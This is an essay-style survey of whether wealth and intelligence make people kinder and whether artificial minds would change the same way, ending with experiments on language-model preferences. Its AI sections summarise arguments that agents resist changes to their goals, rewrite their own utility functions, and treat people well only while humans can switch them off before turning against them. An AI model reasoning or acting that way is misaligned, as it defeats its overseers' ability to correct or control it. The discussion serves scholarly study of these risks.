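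These figures probably overstate how generous most people would be. Big Think explains that the participants had signed up through the social-media channels of TED, which publishes talks, and that they had to spend all the money within three months, without saving or investing any. A dinner or holiday they shared with someone else counted as benefiting others. The comparison between countries is more informative. The gift raised recipients' income by about 10 per cent in the rich countries and 125 per cent in the poor ones, yet both groups spent similar amounts in ways that helped others, although recipients in rich countries gave significantly more to charity. Perhaps people in poor countries knew more individuals who needed help, and people in rich countries were more used to helping through organisations.

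People sometimes share a smaller fraction of a larger windfall. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, 516 participants decided what fraction of a lottery prize of €5, €100 or €1,000 they would give away if they won. When the prize was larger, they pledged more money but a smaller fraction of the prize, though they still pledged about 20 per cent at €1,000. The number of people who shared half hardly changed, but nobody gave away everything once the prize was large. Tom's giving follows the same pattern, but his utility function may not explain these results, because winning €5 hardly makes anyone richer. People may give away the whole €5 because it is a cheap way to feel generous, and the same feeling costs 200 times as much when the prize is €1,000.

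These experiments are consistent with people having a fixed concern for others, which they can afford to act on more when they have more money. None suggests that money turns people into egoists or saints, but even the longest experiment lasted only three years.

### Values in richer countries

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed two hypotheses to explain how a society's values might change as it grows richer. According to his scarcity hypothesis, people value most what they are short of, so those who have enough food and safety care more about freedom, belonging and self-expression. According to his socialisation hypothesis, people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in.

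The scarcity hypothesis is compatible with a fixed utility function, like Ruth's giving. The socialisation hypothesis isn't, because it implies that two people with the same income and options today will want different things if one grew up hungry. It also implies that a society's values change slowly. Suppose 20 per cent of people who grew up poor put self-expression first, and 60 per cent of those who grew up secure do. If a poor country suddenly becomes secure and a new generation replaces half its adults over the next 30 years, the share rises from 20 to 40 per cent, even if nobody changes their mind.

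Inglehart tested these ideas with the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since the early 1980s. According to Forethought, the main result is that as societies industrialise and then move to a knowledge-based economy, they tend to shift from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values and from "survival" to "self-expression" values. Traditional values centre on religion and deference to authority, and survival values centre on economic and physical security. People with self-expression values are typically more tolerant of minorities and foreigners.

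In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals*, the economist Robin Hanson adds that when a country's wealth jumps, these values do too, but that within a country, the people who hold them aren't richer on average. If so, a person's own wealth matters less than the society around her. This could be why three years of payments barely changed American recipients' politics.

Calling this trend moral progress requires a standard, and people who grew up in modern societies will naturally prefer modern values. Slate Star Codex points out that a European in 1750 could have looked back on 300 years of conquest and concluded that colonialism was moral progress. Forethought suggests that the modern preference for small families may have been an enormous loss under total utilitarianism, which favours as much total happiness as possible. If American women had kept having four children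 each, over a billion people might now be enjoying life in a rich democracy.

### Does income cause democracy?

Richer countries also tend to be more democratic, but the same history may have made them both rich and democratic. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared tested this in 2008 by comparing each country with its own past.

| | Income at first | Income later | Democracy at first | Democracy later |
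|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 20 | 30 | 8 | 9 |
| Southland | 4 | 12 | 2 | 3 |

Southland's income tripled while Northland's grew by only half, but both became more democratic by the same amount. Northland is richer and more democratic at both dates, but some lasting difference between the countries, such as how they were colonised, could explain that gap without income causing democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where the link between income and democracy disappeared once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. They suggested that events centuries ago had put some countries on a path towards both wealth and democracy.

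This result doesn't rule out an effect that takes generations. If Inglehart is right that people form their values when young, thirty years of growth would mostly change the values of people who aren't yet in power. The result also concerns institutions, not attitudes, and people can become more tolerant under a dictator who ignores them. But it is a good reason not to infer causes from a chart of rich and poor countries. Causal claims based on the World Values Survey also need comparisons within countries, like the jumps Hanson mentions.

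In 2015, Nicolas Baumard and colleagues proposed that affluence explains why movements that preached self-restraint and compassion appeared in Greece, India and China at roughly the same time, more than two thousand years ago. Earlier religions had mostly centered on rituals and offerings meant to bring good harvests or victory. Baumard and colleagues measured affluence using estimates of the energy available per person in each society, and found that it predicted the new movements better than the size or complexity of states did. They suggested that people who are secure are freer to think about the long term, which makes self-control and cooperation more attractive.

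A handful of ancient regions is a small sample, though, and ideas could travel between them, so they may not be independent cases. Estimates of ancient wealth are also rough. Richer societies might have had more scribes, who preserved moral teachings that poorer societies also had but never wrote down. And a religion that preaches compassion doesn't necessarily make people compassionate, since followers of such religions have fought many wars.

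### Why growth might change morality

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer an explanation for why richer societies might become more tolerant and more concerned about outsiders. They think humans evolved to limit their moral concern to their own group when they face disease, scarcity or attack, but can extend it when they are safe and have plenty. Slate Star Codex offers a similar explanation based only on disease. Strangers can carry unfamiliar diseases, so people may become more hostile to outsiders where infection is common. Sanitation and antibiotics would then make them more open.

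Hanson thinks people drift back to the values of foragers as wealth reduces their fear. Foragers lived in small, fairly equal groups, but farming required people to accept hierarchy, strict marriage and hard work, and in his account fear helped keep them to these norms.

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks societies have moved towards liberal values because people have been discovering that those values are correct. Against explanations like Hanson's, he argues that evolution had no opportunity to favour a gene that makes people liberal in rich societies, because every society was poor for almost all of human history. Slate Star Codex replies that humans may have general dispositions that produce new results in new conditions. For example, people take aeroplanes when they are in a hurry and buses when they are short of money, although no gene makes them do so.

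Huemer's case depends on many societies reaching similar values, which would be stronger evidence if they had done so independently. Slate Star Codex observes that important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties, but that doesn't make ties objectively correct. India got its parliament after Britain had ruled it. But the alternative explanations also have a weakness, because it is easy to make up opposite stories. As one speaker in the Slate Star Codex dialogue says, people who rarely see anyone starve might just as well lose their compassion.

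The economist Benjamin Friedman argued that growth matters more than the level of wealth. People judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with others and with their own past. When nearly everyone is better off than ten years ago, they worry less about keeping ahead of their neighbours, so they are more willing to let outsiders in and help the poor. When incomes stagnate, the only way to feel successful is to do better than someone else. On this view, a rich country that has stopped growing may become less tolerant, while a much poorer but fast-growing one becomes more tolerant.

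In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three other reasons why values may have converged without any general tendency towards moral progress. One is historical accident. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. Another is that liberal values suit industrial economies, so societies that adopted them prospered. The third is that countries have reasons to conform when they trade with each other and want to avoid war. Outward conformity can turn into real belief. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

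These explanations largely agree about the past but not about what would happen without growth.

| Explanation | If growth stops at a high level | If societies become much poorer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and plenty (Buchanan and Powell) | Concern for outsiders survives while people feel safe | It shrinks, especially if groups threaten each other |
| Return to forager values (Hanson) | The drift slows or stops | Farmers' values return |
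| Moral discovery (Huemer) | Progress can continue | People may keep what they have learned, though hardship could make it harder to act on |
| Growth (Friedman) | Tolerance declines | Tolerance declines further |
| Historical accident | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
| Economic fit | Values last while the economy rewards them | Values come to suit the new economy |
| Pressure to conform | Values last while trade and peace do | Values diverge if trade breaks down |

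Inglehart's hypotheses also imply that any decline would be slow, because adults who grew up secure would keep many of their values. A long stagnation in a rich, safe country would be the best way to tell Friedman's explanation from Buchanan and Powell's. Friedman's would be favoured if people there became steadily more hostile to immigrants while they still felt secure, and Buchanan and Powell's if they became hostile only after a war or an epidemic.

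### The abolition of slavery

Any account of moral progress has to explain the abolition of slavery, for which historians have proposed several causes. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. It was one of the richest countries in the world, which fits the idea that wealth makes people more moral. But wealth alone can't explain the change, because Britain had also grown richer throughout the previous century, while its merchants carried ever more people into slavery.

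Quakers and evangelical Christians led the British campaign against slavery, so religion clearly played a role. But most Christians had tolerated slavery for centuries, and ministers in the American South quoted the Bible to defend it. The campaigners' faith may explain why they persisted, but not why so many people began to listen to them in the late eighteenth century.

The historian Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished slavery because its Caribbean colonies had become less valuable. Seymour Drescher replied that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it, so abolition was a real sacrifice for the country. Slate Star Codex makes a different economic argument, based on who profited from slavery. In the United States, opponents of slavery mostly lived too far north to grow cotton, while its defenders lived farther south, where cotton grew. On this view, Southerners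 developed their hostility to outsiders into a system of racist beliefs because it was so profitable, and Northerners never had the same incentive.

A simple calculation shows how cost could explain such a division even between people with the same utility function. Suppose a planter and a shopkeeper both get utility ln(W) from wealth W, and both would gain 0.1 in utility if slavery ended, apart from any effect on their wealth. Abolition would take 80 per cent of the planter's wealth, which lowers his utility by ln(5), or about 1.6, so he opposes it. The shopkeeper would lose 1 per cent of his wealth to higher sugar prices, which lowers his utility by about 0.01, so he supports it. If both become twice as rich and the percentages stay the same, neither changes his mind, so growth that comes from slavery doesn't make it easier for slaveholders to give slavery up.

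Yet most Britons had little to lose from abolition in 1700 either, and they didn't demand it. Having little to lose may explain who joined the campaign, but it doesn't explain when the campaign began. Campaigners spread new information about the slave ships, and enslaved people resisted. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, they freed themselves by revolution. Forethought stresses that much progress of this kind happened because the victims could argue, protest and organise. It also notes that many countries ended slavery under British pressure, so abolition around the world wasn't a series of separate moral discoveries. What people stood to lose, what they believed and how the enslaved resisted all seem necessary to explain abolition. Greater wealth probably increased support for it mainly among people whose own wealth didn't depend on slavery.

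### Factory farming

Harm to farmed animals has increased as societies have grown richer and factory farming has spread. People now kill about 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought. Chickens can't organize or strike, so they can't exert the kind of pressure that helped to end slavery, and their treatment depends entirely on people who benefit from cheap meat.

Studies of class and generosity don't count the harm caused by consumption. Suppose a poor family eats 10 factory-farmed chickens a year and gives nothing to animal charities. After it becomes rich, it eats 60, and its donations save 20 others from being raised in factory farms. A researcher who measured only donations would find that the family had become kinder to animals, but it is now responsible for a net 40 chickens a year instead of 10. Its concern for animals may be unchanged or even stronger, because wealth increased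 its demand for meat as well as its ability to give.

Slate Star Codex predicts that people will suddenly discover respect for animal rights once they can buy meat grown without animals. If such meat became as cheap and tasty as chicken, most people could stop harming animals while giving up almost nothing, just as the shopkeeper could oppose slavery. Some would find that they had cared all along. Others might begin to care only after they stopped eating chickens, much as Mormons came to disapprove of polygamy after their church gave it up. A survey could distinguish the two groups by asking meat eaters, before the new meat arrives, whether they would vote for a ban on factory farming that took effect only once the substitute was in every shop.

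## Arguments on whether artificial minds would change as humans do

The economist Scott Sumner sees a pattern in which more intelligent agents behave more ethically, and he is cautiously optimistic that it will continue when machines become more intelligent than people. The argument by analogy for this view has three premises:

1. Humans became kinder as they gained wealth, knowledge and time to reflect.
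2. General features of minds, such as intelligence, caused this change.
3. Artificial minds will share those features.

If all three are true, artificial minds should also become kinder as they grow richer and learn more. The argument leaves open whether their utility functions would change. A machine might come to care about people for the first time, or it might act more on a concern it had from the start, as Ruth may have done.

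### How far the human trend supports the analogy

The evidence supports only a weak version of the claim that humans grew kinder. Richer people are slightly more helpful on average and richer societies tend to be more tolerant, but factory farming has spread as societies have grown richer.

In a 2025 response to Sumner, Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, split Sumner's claim in two. He gives at least a 90 per cent chance that the dominant agents of the future will cooperate with each other and have ethics at least as advanced as ours. He is much less sure that they will cooperate with humans. Economists can measure the benefits of cooperation by fairly objective standards, such as life expectancy. But people judge the growth of their concern for others by their current moral standards, so even a fad would look like progress.

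McCluskey points out that parents now give children much less freedom to wander than they used to, like zookeepers who keep animals safe at the expense of their happiness. He can easily imagine AI treating people like that. He also compares how humans treat cats and chickens, and thinks greater wealth has improved their treatment a little but greater intelligence hasn't. A reader replied that even this is too reassuring. Humans share an evolutionary history with other animals, and children grow up with pets and with stories about animals that behave like people. An AI might have no such connection to humans.

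If people did become kinder, intelligence may not have been the cause. The mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard were brilliant, and both were committed Nazis. Buchanan and Powell's explanation for growing tolerance relies on humans' evolutionary history, which a machine would not share.

The analogy therefore faces a dilemma. The mechanisms most likely to operate in any mind, such as spending more on whatever is still scarce, don't favour kindness in particular. Tom and Ruth follow the same budget arithmetic, but only Ruth gives away a larger share as she grows richer. Mechanisms that do favour kindness, such as sympathy, may depend on features that machines lack.

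### Intelligence without human goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends this thesis, defining intelligence narrowly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Under this definition, a machine could be highly intelligent even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on a beach.

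One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover moral truths, and that believing them would motivate it to act morally. Bostrom first appeals to the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. But Bostrom doesn't think the thesis depends on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs could motivate the machine by themselves, a strong enough desire to count sand could outweigh that motivation. The machine might also lack some ability needed to understand morality but not to plan.

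In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung explains that an opponent of the thesis has to show that moral reasoning and knowledge limit which final goals a system can have. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that even humans can reconsider their goals by asking whether they are reasonable and morally defensible, so a superintelligence might do so too. But the ability to reconsider a goal doesn't determine the standard for judging it. A system whose goal is to count grains of sand might ask whether that goal is reasonable and check only whether its counting method is good.

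Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible. It refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but the two could still usually go together in the machines people actually build. Bostrom also allows exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

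*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro thinks almost all systems will have a drive to protect their utility functions from modification. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it want to play checkers too. Suppose it can play 100 games a week and would play 50 of each after the change. Because it now values only chess, it sees the change as a loss of 50 chess games a week.

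The same reasoning can favour changing a goal. If the robot's owner would otherwise scrap it, 50 games of chess are better than none. A system short of money might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting someone's products. Bostrom adds that an agent may change its goals to win others' trust, or because others care what its goals are. It may already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It may also delete part of its utility function to save memory. If storing that part lowers utility by 1 unit, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will make a difference of 100 units, the agent's expected gain from deleting it is 0.9 units.

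Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent foresees the effects of changing its goals and judges them by the goals it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens if either assumption fails. In one of their models, every action also selects the agent's next utility function. The agent gives each moment a utility between 0 and 1 and maximises the expected value of

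u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later moments count for less. If every moment has the same utility u, the sum is u/(1 − γ).

Their example is an agent rewarded for playing chess well. It finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function to give 1 whatever happens. Suppose γ is 0.9 and its chess earns 0.6 per move on average, so carrying on as before is worth 6. If it rewrote its utility function, it would have no reason to play well, and its chess would earn only 0.1 per move by the original utility function.

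| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current function, assuming it will go on playing as well as now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its current function, foreseeing that it will play badly | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, the ignorant agent is indifferent and might make it by accident, and only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will keep choosing optimally by its original utility function, whatever changes it makes to itself. Bill Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but according to Everitt and colleagues, he showed only that leaving its goals alone is one of the agent's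 best policies, while they show that none of its best policies does any real harm to the original goal.

Their theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change would do to it, which may not be true of a real system. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent's goals are good. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the agent to acquire better values as it learned, and learning changes its utility function, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

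Humans seem much less protective of their goals. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. Some also change them willingly, for example when they decide to become parents.

A machine that protects its goals won't willingly acquire a new concern for people, but it may act more on a concern it already has, as Ruth does when she grows richer.

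### Yudkowsky and Soares on reflection

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a sufficiently capable AI would understand what its developers had wanted it to want. But they argue that it would not correct its goals on reflection, because it would use its current preferences to decide what to prefer in future. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people who learn this would still rather have a few children to love than spend all their time in sperm or egg donor clinics.

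Suppose their agent that wants only tiny titanium cubes can make a million of them, but would use a tenth of its resources on friendship if it came to value that as well. It predicts that the change would leave it with 100,000 fewer cubes, so it refuses, however intelligent it is.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast goals with beliefs. An AI that keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments has a reason to improve, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will see on reflection that this desire leads to more such cheesecakes, so by its own standard the desire doesn't need correcting. They think people who expect it to get bored are imagining themselves in its place.

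A real AI would probably have many competing drives instead of a single goal. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such an AI might change as it became smarter, and that it could have second-order preferences about which drives to keep. But they expect these preferences to be strange too, so the AI would change differently from a human. For example, suppose an AI has drives to please its users, write tidy text and finish quickly. A person with these drives might decide that pleasing others mattered most. The AI might instead want its drives to conflict less, and give up pleasing users because that drive caused the most conflict.

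They also think small accidents could determine the result. They know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a thought they had one day when they were about six. If something had prevented the thought that day, it might not have come a few days later, or might have affected them less. A machine that is starting to modify itself could be just as sensitive to what it happens to think of first.

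Curiosity is their example of a human value that an AI might discard. Suppose an AI can run two experiments that cost 2 each. The first has a 10 per cent chance of a discovery worth 30, for an average gain of 1. The second has a 1 per cent chance of a discovery worth 50, for an average loss of 1.5. An impulse to try everything new would make the AI run both and lose 0.5 on average. Once it can calculate the value of the information, it can run only the first and gain 1 on average. If it isn't fond of its curiosity, it then has a reason to remove the impulse.

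But this applies only to drives that an AI treats as means. If an AI valued curiosity for its own sake, as many people do, losing that curiosity would be a loss by its current standard, so it would protect it as it protects its other goals. Similarly, an AI that cared about people would want to go on caring, whereas one that helped them as a rough way to gain their approval might stop once it could calculate when their approval was useful.

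Yudkowsky and Soares have a good argument that reflection alone won't repair an AI's goals. Their prediction that its second-order preferences will be strange is less certain, because a system that learns largely from human writing might also acquire some human ideas about which desires are worth having. Experiments could partly settle whether this happens.

### Reasoning towards ethics

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that Bostrom's own assumptions make an ethical superintelligence more likely than Bostrom allows. Even the goal of making paperclips is too complex for programmers to specify in full, because they would have to settle questions such as whether staples count and whether an object is still a paperclip if nobody is left to use it. The machine would therefore have to learn its final goal. It couldn't do this by checking the goal against a further goal,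 since the further goal would then be the final one. Petersen proposes that it would look for the interpretation that made its beliefs and goals fit together best.

He argues that such an agent also has to fit its goals together over time. Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, though he minds it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. The philosopher Sharon Street describes a woman with the same attitude, Hortense, who schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. To avoid this kind of conflict, an agent has to cooperate with its later selves when it plans.

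Software can copy and divide itself, so a machine would see no sharp line between its later selves and other agents that carry on its goals. Petersen applies the same idea to the agents that came before the machine. The machine carries on the goals of its designers, who in turn carry on the goals of others. If it tries to make its own goals cohere with all of these, it will want to make useful paperclips, which requires leaving people alive to use them. Petersen thinks ethical reasoning is plausibly just this process of reconciling everyone's goals.

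The step backwards is the least convincing part. An agent needs its successors to share its goals so that they will carry out its plans, but it can carry out its own plans without sharing its predecessors' goals. A woman may understand why her great-grandparents wanted a large and pious family without wanting one herself. Petersen also mentions Allan Gibbard's objection to the related view that coherence alone makes an agent ethical. Gibbard thinks there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen hopes to avoid this objection by relying on the machine's beliefs about identity as well as on coherence.

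He concedes that his argument may fail for simple goals. He writes that "we would still be in serious trouble" if programmers could precisely specify an object's alloy, size and shape, and if the goal of making as many as possible were enough to produce a superintelligence. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at about 30 per cent. His summary of the argument has six steps. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent for the overall probability to be 30 per cent.

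In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) connects intelligence with ethics through the way children learn. To predict what people around her will do, an infant has to represent their goals and beliefs, including those that differ from her own. She also has to trust people before she has evidence that they are reliable, because otherwise she would never get that evidence. In their second year, children spontaneously try to help strangers finish tasks. At three or four, they may resist an adult's rule because they think it is harmful or unfair.

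On this view, people solve problems well largely because they can cooperate and share what they know. Self-driving cars that shared their data would learn faster than cars that each kept it to gain an advantage. Railton notes that psychopaths, contrary to their popular image, tend to have problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes. He suggests that if ethical sensitivity and intelligence have common roots, removing ethical sensitivity from a highly intelligent system might seriously damage its intelligence. The system wouldn't need human feelings, as long as it could model what others want and give those wants some weight for their own sake.

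But a confidence trickster also needs to know what others want, and an agent can get better at predicting people without giving their goals any weight. Railton accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but argues that exploiting a community of people who share knowledge is different from building one. This distinction helps his case if a machine needs humans as partners. McCluskey worries that a machine that could make thousands of copies of itself might build such a community with them and have little use for people. Railton mainly asks how machines could become sensitive to ethics, and his answer is compatible with Bostrom's claim that intelligent machines without this sensitivity are also possible.

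### Doubts that goals stay separate from intelligence

Jessica Taylor, who works on the theory of AI agents, argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree. This view, which she calls the obliqueness thesis, rejects both the claim that all intelligent minds converge on the same goals and the claim that goals are independent of intelligence. One reason she gives is that intelligent agents revise their ideas about what exists. Suppose someone wants to survive and thinks this means keeping the same atoms. If they learn that swapping one atom for an identical one makes no difference, they have to decide what they wanted all along, and their old utility function may not determine the answer.

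Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are hard to separate. If a project's success depends on whether a theory is true, an AI that gives the theory a 50 per cent chance and values success at 10 will value the project at 5. So will an AI that gives the theory a 25 per cent chance and values success at 20. If we can redescribe a difference in values as a difference in beliefs, and beliefs change with intelligence, it isn't obvious which part of a mind would stay fixed.

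Wei Dai questioned whether this makes much practical difference. If superintelligences don't all end up with the same values, people still have to make sure that theirs ends up with good ones. Taylor says her thesis doesn't imply that superintelligences will be good. The thesis weakens the claim that an intelligent machine would keep its original goals, but gives no reason to expect the machine to change as humans do.

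A goal may also stop controlling a mind even if no one rewrites the goal. Suppose one part of an AI scores possible futures by a simple rule, while the parts that predict and plan keep improving. Those parts could develop drives of their own and work around the rule. Someone who believes in goal preservation can accept that this might happen in early systems but still expect a more advanced one to settle on some goal and protect it.

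Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts that intelligence and goals are independent, and thinks this may lead machines to avoid becoming more intelligent. An AI that improves itself faces the same danger as humans who build AI, since the result may not share its goals. Reusing the program that rewarded it during training wouldn't solve this, because training often produces goals that differ from what it rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys that were always scarce. When they later gave it more keys than it could use, it still collected them all. Similarly, an AI that came to value bending metal into paperclips might train a successor that valued casting them, and the two would compete for metal. Even an exact copy could be a rival if each wanted to do the bending itself.

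Salib says that what an AI does depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and preserving its goals when it does. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and preserving its goals the hardest. He therefore predicts that AI progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, at least if the decision is left to AIs. Competition might push them to improve themselves anyway, but he thinks AIs could cooperate to prevent this more easily than humans can.

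However, recognising a risk isn't always a reason to avoid it. Suppose an AI can bend 100 tonnes of metal. An improved version would bend 1,000 tonnes if it kept the AI's goal and none if it didn't. If the AI wants as much bent metal as possible, it should improve itself whenever the chance of keeping its goal is above 10 per cent. Its developers might also improve it without asking. If Salib is right despite this, machines would avoid the growth that is supposed to make them kinder.

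### Which human mechanisms could operate in a machine

The analogy may hold for some causes of human change and fail for others.

| Mechanism | What an artificial mind would need | Whether it would change in the human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Budget arithmetic | Several desires that compete for limited resources | Only if its other desires fill up faster than its desire to help |
| Temptation | Trained impulses that can override its plans | Only if its plans are kinder than its impulses |
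| Bargaining between drives | Separate drives that can each influence decisions | Only if a drive to help people has a strong position |
| Learning its own tastes | Uncertainty about its goals, and experiences that count as evidence about them | Only if it has an undiscovered taste for helping |
| Sympathy | A model of how others are doing, and a desire that they do well | Yes, if its concern includes people |
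| Social pressure | Dependence on others who can see what it does | Yes, while it depends on people who reward kindness |

Budget arithmetic needs the least, but it could easily make a machine less kind. Suppose an AI's utility function is

U = x + 50 ln(h)

where x is the number of cubes it makes and h is the help it gives people, and each costs 1 per unit. Another cube always adds 1, while another unit of help adds about 50/h, so the AI never buys more than 50 units of help. With a wealth of 50 it spends everything on people, with 100 it spends half, and with 10,000 it spends half a per cent. People who had known it only when it was poor would have thought it a saint.

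An agent with a limited goal may still leave no resources for others. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might use any amount of further resources to check the count, because each check makes it slightly more certain that there are 32. The checks become less and less useful, but the agent has no better use for the resources.

*Willpower, Human and Machine* suggests a reason early AI systems could be subject to temptation. If training first produces reflexes and later adds a planner, the planner will at first be worse than the reflexes at most tasks. The system may then keep relying on its reflexes in situations where the planner would choose differently, much as a dieter reaches for crisps. More self-control would not always be an improvement, though people tend to assume it would. If training gave an AI a reflex to be helpful and a planner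 that cared only about cubes, the AI would become less helpful as its self-control improved.

Bargaining between an artificial mind's drives might not last. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) describes a system that wants to play both chess and checkers and has to decide how to weigh them. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify such goals and express them as a utility function. If a system fixed the weights of its drives in this way, a drive to help people that was weak at the time might stay weak permanently.

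A machine could learn its own tastes much as Ruth did when she tried volunteering, by treating each experience as evidence about a utility function it already had. It would then have no reason to resist learning, unlike the agent in Everitt and colleagues' example, whose utility function changes as it learns. But the machine can only discover preferences it already has, so an AI with no concern for people could volunteer at a shelter many times and learn only that it prefers making cubes.

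Sympathy is the mechanism most likely to move an AI's motivations in the same direction as humans', but an AI might feel it mainly for its own copies, as people often favour their relatives. An AI could respond to social pressure without caring about people. For example, a machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi may treat people well while it needs their electricity and they could switch it off. Bostrom warns that it would turn against them as soon as it expected that doing so would let it calculate more digits.

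Social pressure could have a more lasting effect if it gave the machine a reason to change its goals. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss out on good deals because others don't trust it to keep its promises. It might therefore make keeping them a final goal and let others verify the change. It would then want to keep its promises even when it no longer needed anyone's help. But people would have to be able to inspect its goals and make the deal while it still needed them.

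## What experiments on language models show

Researchers mostly infer the preferences of a language model, a program trained to predict text, by offering it choices. But a model can give a new answer without having a new preference. It may misread a question, repeat what it did earlier in the conversation, or respond to a detail of the wording. A conversation also normally leaves the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, unchanged, so any shift disappears when the next conversation starts. A lasting change of preference would usually take further training.

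### Whether choices fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a function that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model picks x over y is

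P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better one 84 per cent of the time.

The fitted functions predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested, compared with 25 per cent expected from random answers. Some of this consistency extended beyond choosing "A" or "B". When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

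In one experiment, the answers of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that it gave such answers because it was forced to choose. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, it chose that for every pair.

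A person who values two things equally may still habitually pick one of them when forced to choose. But such a habit can't easily explain a rate of ten to one, because it should stop mattering once one option saves more lives. The model may also give the neutral answer only because its developers trained it to avoid ranking nationalities. Researchers could test whether the preference remains by offering the model ten American lives against one Japanese life, with the neutral answer available. If it always chose to save the ten, the exchange rate would be an artefact of the forced format. If it chose the one, adding a neutral answer would have changed its answers about equal numbers of lives without removing the preference.

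Khan and colleagues also put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries whose citizens had answered the same questions, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, models rated job applicants' cover letters, and the largest shift came from asking them to explain their reasoning first.

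The two papers are compatible, because Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different sizes while Khan and colleagues compared ways of asking. A larger model may be more consistent within one format and still answer differently in another. Averaging over formats doesn't fully solve this, because a model that answers "A" whichever outcome comes first will look indifferent between the outcomes when it only has a habit of answering "A".

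### Prices and budgets

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, much the same test that Andreoni and Miller had given students. The model divided 100 points between itself and a stranger at 25 different pairs of prices, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. In 81 of the repetitions, its choices fully satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

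The researchers also scored consistency from 0 to 1. A score of 0.95 means that adjusting the budgets by 5 per cent would remove every violation. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 0.997, compared with 0.967 for people in a parallel experiment. Nearly all simulated subjects who chose at random (99.9 per cent) violated the axiom.

A model doesn't need to care about anyone to pass this test. A program that always spent half its points on each person would get a perfect score, because its choices maximise ln(x) + ln(y), where x and y are the two payoffs. GPT-3.5-turbo, however, did change its split when prices changed. The utility function Chen and colleagues estimated for it implies that it would spend about 48 per cent of its points on the stranger at equal prices and about 66 per cent if giving cost half as much. Their function for people implies 18 per cent at equal prices.

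The consistency depended on how the researchers presented the choices.

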